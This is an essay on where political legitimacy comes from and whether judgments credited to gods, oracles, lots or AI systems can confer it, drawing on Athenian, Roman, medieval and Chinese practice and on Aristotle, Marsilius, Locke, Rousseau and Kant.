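# Political Legitimacy and Non-Human Judgment

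## Legitimacy, judgment and the three roles a judgment can play

Political legitimacy is the moral right to make decisions that bind other people and to enforce those decisions. Governments claim this right when they tax people, imprison them or flood a valley for a reservoir, and philosophers disagree about where it comes from. On one view, it comes from human judgment, so a decision is rightful only if people have thought about what ought to happen. Many societies have put public questions to gods, oracles or the drawing of lots, and governments can now put them to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Non-human judgments are the conclusions that people attribute to such sources, whether or not a god or a machine actually judges anything. Accepting these judgments in binding decisions might preserve a government's legitimacy or destroy it.

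Bodies other than states also need this right. *Legitimacy*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy, defines legitimacy as a ruling organisation's standing to exercise authority and power, and includes municipalities among such organisations. A town can therefore serve as an example.

### What legitimacy is

Social scientists often use the word differently. For Max Weber, the German sociologist, a regime was legitimate when its subjects believed in it, and he traced that belief to long tradition, faith in a leader or trust in the law (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Political Legitimacy*, 2010). "Perceived legitimacy" is a clearer name for this, because the belief can be false. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, point out that someone who calls police facial recognition illegitimate is not making a claim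 about public opinion. They add that Enron and Volkswagen were seen as upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. Those cases concern reputation more than any right to rule, but they show how wrong public belief can be.

The political theorist David Beetham took a position between Weber's and the philosophers'. He held that power is legitimate when its holders can justify it in terms of their subjects' beliefs, so even on his view, counting the subjects who approve of it would not show whether it is legitimate.

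Power without the right to rule is easier to recognise. An occupying army, for example, may keep order and secure obedience. Philosophers call a body that does this a de facto authority, and it usually succeeds because enough people think it has the right to rule. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, made almost no distinction between having such power and having the right to rule. He argued that a people who promise obedience to a conqueror give him as good a title as a people who choose their sovereign. Most later theorists require more than this for a right to rule.

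They also disagree about what the right contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes a liberty to issue and enforce directives from a power to create duties. If a government with that power sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, drivers have a new duty. One can ask who holds the right and how they acquired it without settling this dispute.

Legitimacy is separate from the quality of decisions, and this distinction causes the most trouble. Stone and Mittelstadt imagine that you are an excellent investor and your friend is a reckless one. You would manage your friend's money better, and you care how things turn out, but you have no right to manage it. Stone and Mittelstadt use the philosopher Seth Lazar's division of questions about power into who holds it, how they use it and for what ends, and argue that good answers about "how" and "what" do not answer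 the question of "who". Conversely, the apartheid government of South Africa had no right to rule, but its police had good reason to enforce the law against murder.

This is persuasive about friends and money. It is less decisive about government, where somebody has to decide for everyone, and some philosophers, most famously Joseph Raz, do base the right to rule on how well the ruler decides. According to Raz's "normal justification thesis", one person normally has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying the first person's directives than by working things out alone. Raz may be wrong, but we can't show that by definition. Defining legitimacy as a right only means that anyone who concludes that someone may rule because they rule well has to argue for that inference.

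### Four accounts of where the right comes from

Most theories of legitimacy belong to one of four families, though many philosophers combine them.

- Consent: a government has the right to rule only those who have agreed to its rule.
- Public justification: the use of political power is rightful when reasons that all reasonable people could accept support it, whether or not anyone has actually agreed.
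- Democratic procedure: a decision is rightful because it came out of a process in which the people it binds could take part as equals.
- Good results: the right belongs to whichever institutions best secure what matters, such as happiness, justice or the protection of basic rights.

All four have well-known difficulties. David Hume objected to John Locke that few people have ever agreed to be governed. Public justification needs more shared reasons than reasonable people have. The philosopher David Estlund asks defenders of fair procedure why an election is better than a coin toss, which is also fair. Those who look to results have to explain the case of the reckless friend.

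### What a judgment is

A judgment is a conclusion about what is true, right or best that someone reaches by weighing considerations. A person can judge that a dam should be built as well as that it would hold. Hobbes used the word more narrowly in *Part I* of *Leviathan*, where he called judgment the last opinion in a search for the truth about past or future, and will the last appetite in deliberation about good and evil. His distinction between judgment and will is still useful.

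A visit to the dentist shows how judgment differs from preference, consent, will and calculation. The patient would like to keep the tooth, which is a preference and needs no reasons. The dentist studies the X-ray, considers how the last filling fared and concludes that the tooth has to go. This conclusion is a judgment, and it could be mistaken. By signing a form, the patient consents to what would otherwise be an assault, and a patient can consent while privately thinking the dentist wrong. The patient is frightened but resolves to stay in the chair, which is an act of will. The receptionist then adds up the bill by calculation, since anyone who follows the rules of addition gets the same total without having to weigh anything.

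In the chapter on counsel in *Leviathan*, Hobbes drew nearly the same line between calculation and judgment. He argued that when a task has infallible rules, such as those of geometry for engines and buildings, someone who has learned the rule gives better advice than someone with any amount of experience alone. Without such rules, the most experienced person has the best judgment. He thought that advising a commonwealth takes both long study and much experience.

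Votes are harder to classify. On the aggregative view of democracy, an election adds up preferences, and Capriati (2025), in *Fictional Mechanical Minds*, quotes the political theorist Jon Elster's comparison of voting with buying and selling. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought instead that each citizen votes on what the common good requires, and so can be wrong about it. The Condorcet jury theorem assumes something like Rousseau's view, because it concerns a choice between two options of which one is correct. If each voter judges independently and is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is even more likely to be right, and the probability rises with the number of voters. If voters were only reporting tastes, they would have nothing to be right about. The claim that democracy relies on human judgment therefore assumes that voters are making judgments and not just expressing preferences.

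### One dam, three roles

Suppose that a town floods every few winters. A dam upstream would stop the floods and drown four farms.

The council hires a hydrologist, who studies the river records and concludes that the town should build. The councillors may act on the report, order another one or set it aside. The hydrologist's judgment has an evidence role, meaning that it is advice others may weigh or ignore. A doctor's diagnosis has the same role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the doctor as an example of a theoretical authority, someone whose judgment is a reason to believe something. Hobbes called such advice counsel and held that nobody can be obliged to follow it.

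Now suppose the question goes to a panel of three whose majority ruling is binding. The panellists read the same records and reach the same conclusion for the same reasons. This time the farmers have to leave, and a councillor who thinks the panel is wrong has to release the money anyway. The panellists' judgments have a decision role because they settle the matter or count toward settling it. Such a ruling is a reason to act whatever its content, so long as it comes from the right body in the right form. For Raz, it also displaces some of the reasons the councillor would otherwise have weighed, which is why people describe obedience as a surrender of judgment.

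The farmers may ask who gave three people the right to flood their land. The town's residents did, by voting to create the panel and give it this one question. They judged that the panel should decide, though they did not vote on the dam itself and many may have no opinion about it. Their judgment has an authorising role, meaning that it gives someone, or something, the right to decide. Large states usually work this way. Stone and Mittelstadt use the example of insurance, where a legislature gives companies the power to set premiums and limits how they may do it, but never sets a premium itself.

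Advice can turn into a decision. Hobbes noticed that if a man covenants to follow advice, "then is the counsel turned into the nature of a command". This can also happen without a covenant. American courts have used COMPAS, a commercial program that scores the risk defendants pose, to help decide whom to detain before trial. The judge still signs the order, but Stone and Mittelstadt argue that the arrangement gave the program's maker a share of a power that had belonged to the state, and that this new relation needed its own justification. A judgment therefore has an evidence role only if the people who receive it can really set it aside, and the wording of the rules may not reveal whether they can.

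A decision can also be made with no judgment in the decision role. Capriati describes three readers in a library who disagree about whether to close a window. They could toss a coin, fight, take a vote, or leave it to the person sitting nearest, who knows whether insects come in. A coin toss would settle the question without any judgment, human or non-human. Removing human judgment from a decision is therefore different from adding non-human judgment, a distinction that matters for the drawing of lots.

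A judgment is admissible in a role if accepting it there does not make the resulting decision illegitimate. Admissibility has to be relative to a role. A councillor who consults coffee grounds before voting on the dam is foolish, but the vote is still the council's. That would not be so if a town charter bound the council to obey the grounds. Capriati, who uses "legitimacy" in Weber's sense, argues that if a government's whole claim to rule is that it can find the correct decisions, coffee grounds could qualify, but only if people were willing to assume, and to demonstrate, that the grounds carried relevant information. The same condition would apply to a machine, but meeting it would not satisfy someone who thinks, as Stone and Mittelstadt do, that deciding well gives nobody the right to decide.

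### Three claims in one sentence

"Legitimacy has always depended on human judgment" sounds like one claim. It is at least three, and different evidence bears on each.

The historical claim is that people have always located the right to rule in human judgment. Because the claim concerns perceived legitimacy, a defender cannot save it by saying that those people were mistaken. A single well-documented society would refute it if its people believed that a god's choice, and no human being's, made a ruler rightful. The claim already looks weak, because on the usual account consent became the main source of legitimacy in European thought only in the seventeenth century, when it began to displace theories of natural law and divine authority. A defender can reply that priests had to interpret the god. That may well be true, but it concerns how the institution worked, not where its subjects thought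 the right came from.

The practical claim is that institutions could not run without human thought. An institution that made and carried out binding decisions over a sustained period, with no person doing the thinking, would refute it, but an AI system that held an office in name while officials did the work would not. The claim should also specify a period, because even a long record of human administrators is much better evidence that institutions have needed human thought until now than that they always will.

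The constitutive claim is that only human judgment could confer the right to rule. Historical evidence cannot refute it, since everyone in the past might have been wrong about what made their rulers rightful. Refuting it would take a sound argument that the right can come from something else. Several philosophers think they have one. Functionalists hold that a state may rule, whether or not its subjects agree, because its rule is necessary for ends that morality makes compulsory, such as a minimally just system of cooperation. On their view, people can recognise legitimacy by judging well, but their judgment does not create it. A. John Simmons, who defends consent, replies with the case of a state that seizes a neighbour's territory and then governs it well. Most people feel that the annexed population has a complaint. Functionalists respond that real annexations nearly always bring injustice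 and violence, and that people are reacting to these. If the population would still have a complaint without either, that would be a serious problem for functionalism.

The philosopher Fabienne Peter sorts theories of legitimacy by whether they ground it in the citizens' will, in moral facts or in someone's superior knowledge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that theories of the will have dominated. But people can consent to something without judging it to be right, like the patient who signs while doubting the dentist. A strict consent theorist should therefore reject the constitutive claim and say that human agreement confers the right, however little thought went into it. Few would go that far. Consent normally counts only if it is voluntary and informed, and Stone and Mittelstadt take "informed" to mean knowing enough to reach a well-considered decision. Judgment is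 then a condition of valid consent, which is a weaker role than being the source of the right.

Even in its strongest form, the constitutive claim applies only to the authorising role. If the town's residents voted to let a machine rule on the dam, human judgment would still have conferred the right to decide. Anyone who thinks such a vote would be void needs a further premise about what people can hand over or what kind of thing can receive it.

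## Public decisions referred to gods, oracles and lots

In 352/1 BC the Athenian assembly voted to let the god Apollo decide what should happen to some fields. Apollo made the decision, but the people gave him the right to make it, much as a town might vote to let a machine make decisions about its dam. Other societies believed that a god had chosen their ruler, and those beliefs bear more directly on the claim that people have always based the right to rule on human judgment. How far any of these institutions counts against that claim depends on who asked the question, who interpreted the answer, who could challenge it and what it settled.

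### Apollo and the sealed jugs

The fields belonged to the sanctuary of Demeter and her daughter Kore at Eleusis, near the border between Athens and Megara. They probably lay just outside the boundary of the sacred land proper, and farmers were already working them. Athens could rent them out and spend the money on repairing the temple and building it a porch, or it could leave them uncultivated for the goddesses. Much of the decree survives on a broken marble slab, which De Martinis (2017), in *Decreto concernente la terra sacra del santuario di Eleusi*, translates and explains. The procedure went like this:

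1. The secretary of the council writes the two options on two identical pieces of tin.
2. In front of the assembly, a presiding officer rolls up each piece, wraps it in wool and puts it in a bronze jug.
3. The presiding officer shakes the jug and draws the pieces out one at a time. The first goes into a gold jug and the second into a silver one.
4. Another official closes the jugs with the public seal, and any Athenian who wants to can add his own.
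5. The treasurers of Athena carry the jugs up to the Acropolis.
6. The people choose three men, who travel to Delphi and ask Apollo whether Athens should follow the writing in the gold jug or the writing in the silver one.
7. When the three return, someone reads Apollo's answer and the pieces of tin aloud to the assembly, and the city does whatever the chosen piece prescribes.

Apollo spoke at Delphi through a priestess, the Pythia. Neither she nor the envoys could have known what was in the jugs, so bribing them would have been pointless. De Martinis observes that only Apollo could have known what he was choosing, and mentions a suggestion that the Athenians distrusted the Pythia and the Phocians, who then controlled Delphi.

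Apollo's answer cost the city money. The Athenian historians Philochorus and Androtion report that he thought it better not to farm the fields, and Athens consecrated them. Work on the porch seems to have stopped at about this time, probably for lack of funds, and resumed only in 336.

The same decree assigned ten citizens and five members of the council to decide where the boundary of the sacred land ran, so the Athenians did not send every hard question to Delphi. A city could normally decide to farm land like this without asking a god. De Martinis favors the historian Hugh Bowden's suggestion that the fields had yielded poorly and that many Athenians took this as a sign that farming them was sacrilege. If Bowden is right, they asked Apollo because he, unlike a committee, could know what the goddesses wanted.

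The assembly framed the question and wrote both possible answers, so it must have been willing to accept either. The reply needed no interpretation. The council could add anything missing from the decree, but the surviving text mentions no appeal against Apollo's choice. Apollo's judgment therefore had a decision role, while the people of Athens kept the authorising role.

*On the Decline of Delphic Divination in the Fourth Century BCE* calls the method unique among the 600 or so oracles that ancient sources attribute to Delphi, and argues that the Athenians were using writing to control the god. Bowden thinks it may have been the Athenians' standard practice. De Martinis points out that Philochorus and Androtion never mention the jugs, so without the slab we would assume that the envoys had simply asked the Pythia what to do. Other short reports could have left out the same procedure, but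 nobody can show that they did, so this is the only secure case.

Oracles could also play a smaller part in public decisions. *State and religion in Athenian inscriptions* describes an earlier decree, from no later than about 435 BC, on offerings of barley and wheat at Eleusis. The decree cites tradition and "the oracle from Delphi", but a drafting board of Athenians proposed it, and the decree itself set the share of the harvest that farmers should give.

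### A consul watches the sky

Roman magistrates asked Jupiter for permission more than for advice. Before holding an assembly, the presiding magistrate "took the auspices", which meant looking for signs, such as the behaviour of birds, that Jupiter allowed the business to go ahead that day. The signs did not show whether a bill was good. A magistrate or an augur, a member of the college of priests expert in such signs, could stop the meeting by announcing a bad omen he had seen.

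This gave the people who read the signs a good deal of power. The commentary *Antony's Fake Auspices* quotes Cicero asking what could be more impressive than the power to make consuls resign, refuse permission for an assembly, or annul laws passed illegally. He was an augur praising his own college, so he may have exaggerated.

In 59 BC the consul Marcus Bibulus lost a confrontation with his colleague, Julius Caesar, and shut himself in his house. According to *Attempts at Rescinding Caesar's Bills of 59 B.C* (1977), he issued repeated edicts declaring that he would watch the sky for omens until the year ended and that any lawmaking in the meantime would be illegal. Caesar carried on passing laws, which his opponents later tried and failed to have rescinded. Bibulus was probably the first magistrate to use sky-watching to block laws on this scale, and Caesar the first to ignore it in this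 way.

In the Roman system, a magistrate put a question to Jupiter, and either the magistrate or a rival read the answer. Other magistrates, the augurs and the Senate could all dispute the reading. Jupiter's judgment could only veto public business on a particular day. It is hard to believe that Bibulus was reporting Jupiter's judgment, since he announced months in advance what signs he would see.

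An official's religious objection could still be used against him. In 44 BC, Mark Antony raised one to Dolabella's election as consul but later accepted him as his colleague. *Antony's Fake Auspices* points out that the objection then tainted everything the two did together, and Cicero drew public attention to this.

### Trial by ordeal

Medieval European courts put questions of guilt to God, usually when witnesses and oaths had failed to settle them. In the ordeal of hot iron, a priest blessed the iron and the accused carried it a few paces. Court officials or clergy inspected the bandaged hand three days later. A clean wound meant innocence and a festering one meant guilt.

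The court decided who should undergo which test and on what charge. God's judgment then decided the case, at least officially, but kings did not always accept it. The chronicler Eadmer tells of fifty men whom William II of England accused of taking his deer. They all carried the hot iron and came away unburnt. William declared that from then on he would do the judging, since anyone's prayers could sway God's judgment. Under Henry II's Assize of Clarendon, in 1166, a man with a very bad reputation had to leave the country even if he passed the ordeal of water.

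In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council, an assembly of the Western Church under Pope Innocent III, forbade clergy to bless ordeals. The blessing made a burn count as an answer from God, so courts could not easily continue ordeals without it. In 1219 the English government told its judges to use other methods, and juries of local men gradually took over. The churchmen who had attacked the ordeal mostly objected that demanding a miracle on request put God to the test, which Scripture forbids. Few of them argued that humans should decide guilt instead, and both they and the ordeal's defenders accepted God's authority to judge.

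### Gods who choose rulers

An Athenian who doubted Apollo's choice of jug could still accept the assembly's right to govern, and an English defendant who doubted the verdict could still accept the king's. The Mandate of Heaven and the divine right of kings are a more serious challenge to the historical claim, because in both a non-human judgment gives the ruler his authority.

When the Zhou overthrew the Shang dynasty in China in the eleventh century BC, they said that Heaven had taken its mandate from the Shang kings, who had ruled badly, and given it to the Zhou. People inferred Heaven's verdict from harvests, floods, eclipses and the outcome of rebellions, rather than by putting a question to it. Scholars and officials interpreted the omens, and some used them to reproach emperors. Anyone who thought the emperor had lost the mandate could ultimately prove it only by overthrowing him.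 The doctrine suited whoever won, but under it every dynasty also admitted that it could lose the right to rule.

Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BC, treats the people's contentment as a sign of Heaven's decision. When a pupil asks whether the legendary emperor Yao gave the empire to his successor, Shun, Mencius says that no emperor can give the empire away and that Heaven gave it. Heaven does not speak, so the pupil asks how it did this. Mencius answers that Yao put Shun in charge of the sacrifices and the spirits accepted them, then put him in charge of affairs and the people were content. He quotes an old text according to which Heaven sees as the people see and hears as the people hear.

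Mencius can be read as making the people's acceptance the real source of the right to rule, with "Heaven" as a grand name for that acceptance. It is at least as natural to read the people's contentment as evidence of what Heaven had decided, like the spirits' acceptance of the sacrifices. Mencius does not separate the two. Some rabbis similarly argued that God's choice of a king is revealed through the nation's collective decision. Later defenders of popular sovereignty could draw on both Mencius and these rabbis.

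The divine right of kings gives the people a smaller role. In medieval Europe, popes claimed the authority to judge whether a king had kept to natural law, and an excommunicated king could lose his subjects' obedience. After the Reformation, Protestant kings no longer recognised the pope's authority over them. James VI and I, who ruled Scotland and later England as well, maintained that a king answered only to God. He told Parliament in 1610 that disputing what a king may do at the height of his power is sedition, just as disputing what God may do is blasphemy.

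Under the divine right of kings, too, no one framed a question for God to answer. Birth was usually taken as the sign of God's choice, so the king was identified by his descent, and nobody on earth had standing to contest it. God authorised the king to make decisions, whereas in Athens the people had authorised a god to make them.

### Two reasons for drawing lots

People can draw lots to ask a god a question or to keep anyone's judgment out of a choice. In the First Book of Samuel, the prophet Samuel draws lots among the tribes of Israel and then among the families until the lot falls on Saul, who becomes the first king. In the Acts of the Apostles, the apostles pray and then draw lots to find out which of two men God has already picked to replace Judas.

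Athens filled most of its public offices by lot, a practice now called sortition. Aristotle, in the *Politics*, treated the lot as democratic and election as oligarchic. The usual explanation is that the lot gives every candidate the same chance, while an election favours people who are rich or well known. The lot is attractive because nobody has to judge which candidate is better.

Lots drawn to equalise chances and lots drawn to reveal a god's choice can look identical, but they go wrong in different ways. Loaded dice make the first kind useless because the chances are no longer equal, whereas a god who controls dice could presumably choose through loaded ones. Xenophon reports Socrates's complaint that nobody would pick a ship's pilot by lot. This is a fair objection to a lot that only equalises chances, and defenders of such lots have to reply that governing is less like piloting than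 Socrates thought. The complaint has no force against a god's choice, since the god would know who the best pilot was.

The nineteenth-century French historian Fustel de Coulanges thought the Athenians believed that the gods chose their public officials by lot. Most later historians have disagreed, and Athenian procedures support them. Citizens examined each man picked by lot before he took office and could reject him, which would be odd if they thought a god had chosen him. But Plato, in the *Laws*, wants priests chosen by lot so that the god can have whom he pleases. Athenians were therefore also familiar with the idea that a god could choose through the lot.

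The procedure with the sealed jugs combined a lottery with an oracle. Shaking the bronze jug stopped anyone from arranging which piece of tin went where, and Apollo was then supposed to supply the judgment through his choice. To someone who does not believe in Apollo, the procedure decided the matter at random.

### Ruled by spirits

Many societies have had no human ruler. In *The original political society*, the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued that even these societies belonged to larger "cosmic polities" governed by gods, ancestors and the spirit masters of animal species. His chapter in *On Kings* (2018) develops the argument with examples from particular peoples.

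The Chewong are a few hundred people in the interior of Malaysia who live largely by hunting. Signe Howell, the anthropologist who studied them, found that they had no leaders. Rules covered practically everything they did, and they believed that spirits punished anyone who broke them. When Howell first arrived, in 1977, people were preoccupied with a recent disaster. Some of them had laughed at millipedes that came into their shelter, and mocking forest animals was a serious offence. That night a storm brought down a tree, which killed three people and injured two. The Chewong did not enforce such rules themselves. Marshall Sahlins, another anthropologist, concluded that they had something like the rule of law and a monopoly of force, with no human being in charge of either.

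Sahlins thought that kings imitate gods, and that social scientists are wrong to treat gods as reflections of human rulers. One objection is that the Chewong had long been in contact with Malay kingdoms and might have modelled their gods on kings. Sahlins answered by pointing to the Inuit of the central Arctic, who had no chiefs and lived far from any kingdom, yet feared Sedna, a goddess who controlled the animals they ate.

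Buitron and Steinmüller (2022), in *State legibility and mind legibility in the original political society*, object to calling this government by spirits a state. They argue that spirits lack two capacities that people commonly attribute to states. One concerns coercion, and the other is a systematic way to make a population legible, such as a census. The objection is reasonable, but people could still have believed they were under non-human rule.

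The larger difficulty is that much of Sahlins's evidence is about the spirits' power, not their legitimacy. Someone who expects a giant snake to drown them for mocking an animal need not think that the snake has any right to do it. *On Kings* describes people who fear these authorities and sometimes defy them, as people also do under an occupying army. The explorer Knud Rasmussen came closer to describing a right when he wrote that the Inuit goddess made sure that people showed all souls the respect that ancient rules required. Sahlins makes it very likely that many peoples thought spirits governed them, but it is less clear whether they thought the spirits had a right to do so.

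### Whether humans were judging all along

Somebody had to connect the falling tree with the millipedes. A defender of human judgment can generalise from this that human beings were always the ones judging, because gods do not speak in assemblies and people decide what the gods meant.

According to Herodotus, when the Persians invaded in 480 BC, Delphi promised the Athenians that a wooden wall would keep them safe. Some Athenians thought this meant the old fence around the Acropolis. Themistocles argued that it meant ships, most of the others agreed, and Athens fought at sea. The oracle settled very little until the Athenians had argued about strategy, so its role was closer to evidence than to a decision.

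The economist Peter Leeson makes a similar argument about ordeals. He suggests that guilty people who believed in the ordeal would confess or settle to avoid it. Anyone willing to carry the hot iron was therefore probably innocent, and a priest who understood this could let the iron cool. If Leeson is right, priests were judging guilt while everyone credited God with the verdict, but the method worked only because the accused believed God would judge them.

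Roman politicians may have invented signs from the gods. *O manipulowaniu auspicjami przed zgromadzeniami wyborczymi* (Appel, 2024) discusses possible manipulation before elections and stresses that the sources are hard to interpret. *Human Will and Divine Will in Roman Divination* (Driediger-Murphy, 2011) argues that many of the recorded incidents really happened and that divination had a body of basic rules. Such rules would have limited what anyone could plausibly report.

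Even if Bibulus invented the omens, his edicts were worth issuing only because Romans accepted that a bad omen could invalidate a law. They might have accepted this as a rule of procedure without believing that Jupiter cared about Caesar's bills. In that case the episode is weak evidence that they believed in a divine judge, though it is no evidence that they treated Bibulus's own judgment as authoritative.

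The sealed jugs are the hardest case for the reply. Nobody interpreted anything, and no person's judgment that the fields should lie fallow settled the matter, so if Apollo did not judge it either, nobody did. The Athenians had thought about whether to ask, which options to offer and how to prevent cheating. This supports the practical claim that institutions have needed human thought, but it does not make the choice between the jugs a human judgment.

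Even if the reply were right about every case, it could not save the historical claim, which is about perceived legitimacy. Athens and Rome are weak evidence against that claim, because human institutions kept the authorising role there. Divine right and the Mandate of Heaven are much stronger evidence, though most of what we know about them comes from kings, courts and scholars, and it is harder to recover what ordinary subjects believed. James's lecture to Parliament suggests that divine right may not have been universally accepted. But the historical claim holds only if no society ever sincerely believed such a doctrine, which is very hard to believe.

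A subject who believed in divine right thought that God had made James king, not that her own judgment had. The defender might answer that her judgment was still the foundation, because she had judged that God chose him. This is true only in the sense that every belief about legitimacy rests on human judgment, since people hold it.

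## How the people's judgment became the source of authority

In 1610, James VI and I told Parliament that disputing a king's power was sedition. By then, other writers had been arguing for nearly three centuries that rulers got their power from the people, and this view eventually won out over the idea that God chose the ruler. Some of these writers based authority on the people's judgment, and others on the people's consent or will.

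### Aristotle's feast

In the *Politics*, Aristotle asks who should hold supreme power in a city: the many, the rich, the good, the one best man or a tyrant. Every answer has awkward consequences. If the good hold all the offices, for example, everyone else goes without honour. He then cautiously defends the many. An ordinary man judges less well than an expert, but many ordinary men together may judge better than a few experts, just as a dinner to which many contribute can be better than one that a single person pays for. Different listeners understand different parts of a poem, and together they understand the whole.

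One objection to letting the many judge is that only a doctor can tell whether another doctor has done well. Aristotle answers that a group may still judge as well as the experts, and that a thing's user sometimes judges it better than its maker. The man who lives in a house knows things about it that the builder doesn't, and the guest judges the dinner better than the cook. So Aristotle would let the many elect officials and call them to account, but not hold the highest offices as individuals. He also argues, apart from any claim about their judgment, that a city that shuts out its many poor men will be full of enemies.

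Aristotle gives the many a share of power here mainly because they judge well, so being human is not enough to qualify them. He admits that some crowds do not judge well. If every crowd did, he says, the argument would apply to animals too, and he asks how some men differ from animals.

The argument also does not justify the rule of the many over someone whose virtue and political ability are beyond comparison with everyone else's. Aristotle says such a person would be like a god among men, and that for the citizens to claim authority over him would be like claiming to rule over Zeus. He concludes that they should gladly obey him.

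### Marsilius and the best laws

In *Defensor Pacis* (1324), the physician and philosopher Marsilius of Padua turned Aristotle's defence of the many into a theory of where law comes from. He wrote against the popes' claim that every worldly ruler's power depended on them. Pope John XXII excommunicated him for the book in 1327.

Marsilius of Padua argues that the authority to make laws belongs to whoever can make the best ones. The whole body of citizens, or its "prevailing part", makes the best laws, because many people discussing a proposal judge it more accurately and because nobody knowingly harms himself. The authority therefore belongs to the citizens, who exercise it by voting in a general assembly. They can delegate lawmaking to a few people, who act only on the citizens' instructions.

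Marsilius calls the vote an expression of the citizens' will, but on this argument the quality of their judgment entitles them to vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Marsilius of Padua* explains that he thought of law as the accumulated experience of many generations, "an eye resulting from many eyes". It also reports the historian Cary Nederman's view that popular consent is crucial to the theory. Consent may well matter, but the first premise is about good results, and anyone who accepts it would have to give the authority to another body if that body made better laws.

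Historians disagree about how democratic Marsilius was. Some call him a forerunner of modern democracy. Others think he kept his theory general so that as many rulers as possible could use it against the pope. Much depends on the meaning of the "prevailing part", which sounds as if it could be a small elite. Peonidis, in *Marsilius of Padua as a Democratic Theorist*, argues from the text that it is not a small elite. Even so, Marsilius's citizens did not include women, slaves, foreigners or boys.

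He still held that only God could judge a sinner without error, and he compared a priest who absolves the sinner to a jailer who opens the cell after the judge has ruled. But God's judgment took effect in the next world, and in this one nobody could punish people for breaking a law unless the citizens had authorised it.

### "Who shall be judge?"

Locke argued against divine right, and especially against Sir Robert Filmer, who held that kings had inherited the authority God gave to Adam. In Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), people start without any government. Each has the power to judge and punish breaches of natural law, but they do it badly because they favour themselves, so they agree to set up a common authority. An absolute monarch would be no improvement, because absolute monarchs "are but men" and judge their own cases with nobody to stop them.

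Near the end of the book Locke asks who is to judge whether a prince has betrayed his trust. "The people shall be judge," he answers, because they appointed the prince as their deputy, and whoever appoints a deputy can dismiss him. The people need not be wise to have this right, just as a landowner who is bad at reading accounts may still dismiss his steward. Marsilius thought the citizens have authority because they judge well, whereas Locke thought they may judge because the authority was theirs to begin with, and the prince has it only by their consent.

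If the prince will not accept the people's verdict, no judge on earth is left, and Locke says that the people may appeal to heaven, which in practice means fighting. His example is Jephthah, a commander in the Book of Judges who called on God to judge between Israel and the Ammonites and then went to war. Locke does not claim that God makes the right side win, as trial by combat assumes. God "is judge of the right", but people do not learn his verdict before they have to act, so each man must decide for himself whether he has good cause to fight and will answer to God for that decision on the last day.

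### Rousseau's voters and his lawgiver

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau separates will from judgment more carefully than Locke does. The general will is what the citizens will as members of a community, and its object is the common good. He says the general will is always right, "but the judgment which guides it is not always enlightened". Laws get their authority from the general will, and the citizens need judgment to find out what that will is.

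The people judge what the general will is by voting. According to the chapter *Voting*, a citizen voting on a law gives his opinion on whether it conforms to the general will, not on whether he likes it. If he loses, he was mistaken about the general will. Since that will is also his own, winning would have given him the opposite of what he really willed, and he is still free when he obeys the law.

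This is hard to accept. Losing a vote shows that most people disagreed with you, which is evidence that you were wrong only if majorities tend to be right, as they do under the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem. Rousseau concedes part of this. He says the argument fails once the majority no longer has the qualities of the general will, and he blames factions for that. The general will is also obscure. *An Introduction to Kant's Political Philosophy, via Rousseau* lists several possible meanings, including whatever the majority wants. If the general will were only that, the losing voter would have guessed wrong about what other people wanted, and it is not clear why this should reconcile him to the law.

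Rousseau says the original agreement to form a state is the only law that needs everybody's consent. Anyone who refuses is left out, as a foreigner among citizens. Once the state exists, living there counts as consenting.

In the chapter *The Legislator*, Rousseau says that finding the best laws would take a superior intelligence that understood all the human passions and felt none of them. Its happiness would not depend on ours, yet it would be willing to concern itself with ours. "It would take gods to give men laws," he writes. He plainly thinks such a being would judge better than the people.

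Rousseau still gives the lawgiver no right to make law. The lawgiver can only propose, and the people could not hand over their right to decide even if they wanted to. This is because only the general will can bind individuals, and because nobody can be sure that one individual's will agrees with the general will until the people have voted on it. A long enough record of good proposals might answer the second reason, but not the first. Even a god's judgment about the laws could therefore have only an evidence role in Rousseau's republic.

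In the same chapter, Rousseau argues that the founders of nations used oracles to pass off their own wisdom as the gods', because people who have never lived under good laws cannot follow the arguments for such laws. This could work only on people who already believed that gods had the right to command them.

### Kant's imagined agreement

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant treated the original contract as an idea for testing laws, not as an agreement that people had to have actually made. His essay "Theory and Practice" (1793) argues that lawmakers should ask whether a whole people could possibly agree to a law. A law giving one class hereditary privileges over the rest fails this test. A war tax passes if it falls on everyone in proportion, and subjects who think the war is a mistake may not call the tax unjust for that reason, because it is not for them to judge whether the war is necessary.

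A law can pass the test even if the people would reject it when asked. Authority here comes from a united will that the lawmaker has to imagine, so the lawmaker judges the law, and the people's actual judgment plays no part.

### The argument they share

Locke, Rousseau and Kant disagree about a good deal, but one short argument lies behind all three:

1. No one has natural authority over anyone else.
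2. Each person can judge matters of common concern.
3. So authority has to come from those who are subject to it.

Rousseau states the first premise in the chapter *Slavery*: no man has natural authority over his fellow, and force creates no right. Most of the argument depends on this premise, because if nobody is born a ruler, anyone who claims to rule has to explain where the right came from.

The people are the obvious source of authority, but the premises also leave open that God might have appointed a ruler, or that ruling well might be enough to give someone authority. Locke recognized the first possibility. He says that human beings are equal unless God sets one of them above the rest by a clear declaration of his will. He thought nobody could show that God had done so.

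Parents have authority over small children without their consent, and Filmer said that kings were like fathers. Locke replied that a father's power ends when the child is old enough to understand the law. He argued that adults have no natural masters because they can judge for themselves. If they could not, Filmer's comparison would be much harder to resist.

It matters a great deal whether these premises are about human beings or about anything with the right abilities. Locke's phrase "creatures of the same species and rank" suggests that species matters, but he adds that these creatures have the use of the same faculties. He is explicit in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, where he says that a monkey that could understand general signs and reason with general ideas would be subject to law and in that sense a man.

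Kant held that every rational being has an innate right to freedom and a duty to live under a common government, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*. In "Toward Perpetual Peace," he says that even a nation of devils could set up a state if they had understanding.

Rousseau is harder to classify. He ridicules the emperor Caligula for reasoning that rulers are to their subjects as a shepherd is to his sheep, so either kings were gods or the people were beasts. The obvious reply, that kings are men too, would fail against a ruler who really was a superior kind of being. Rousseau's only answer to such a ruler is his doctrine that a people cannot give away its power to make laws.

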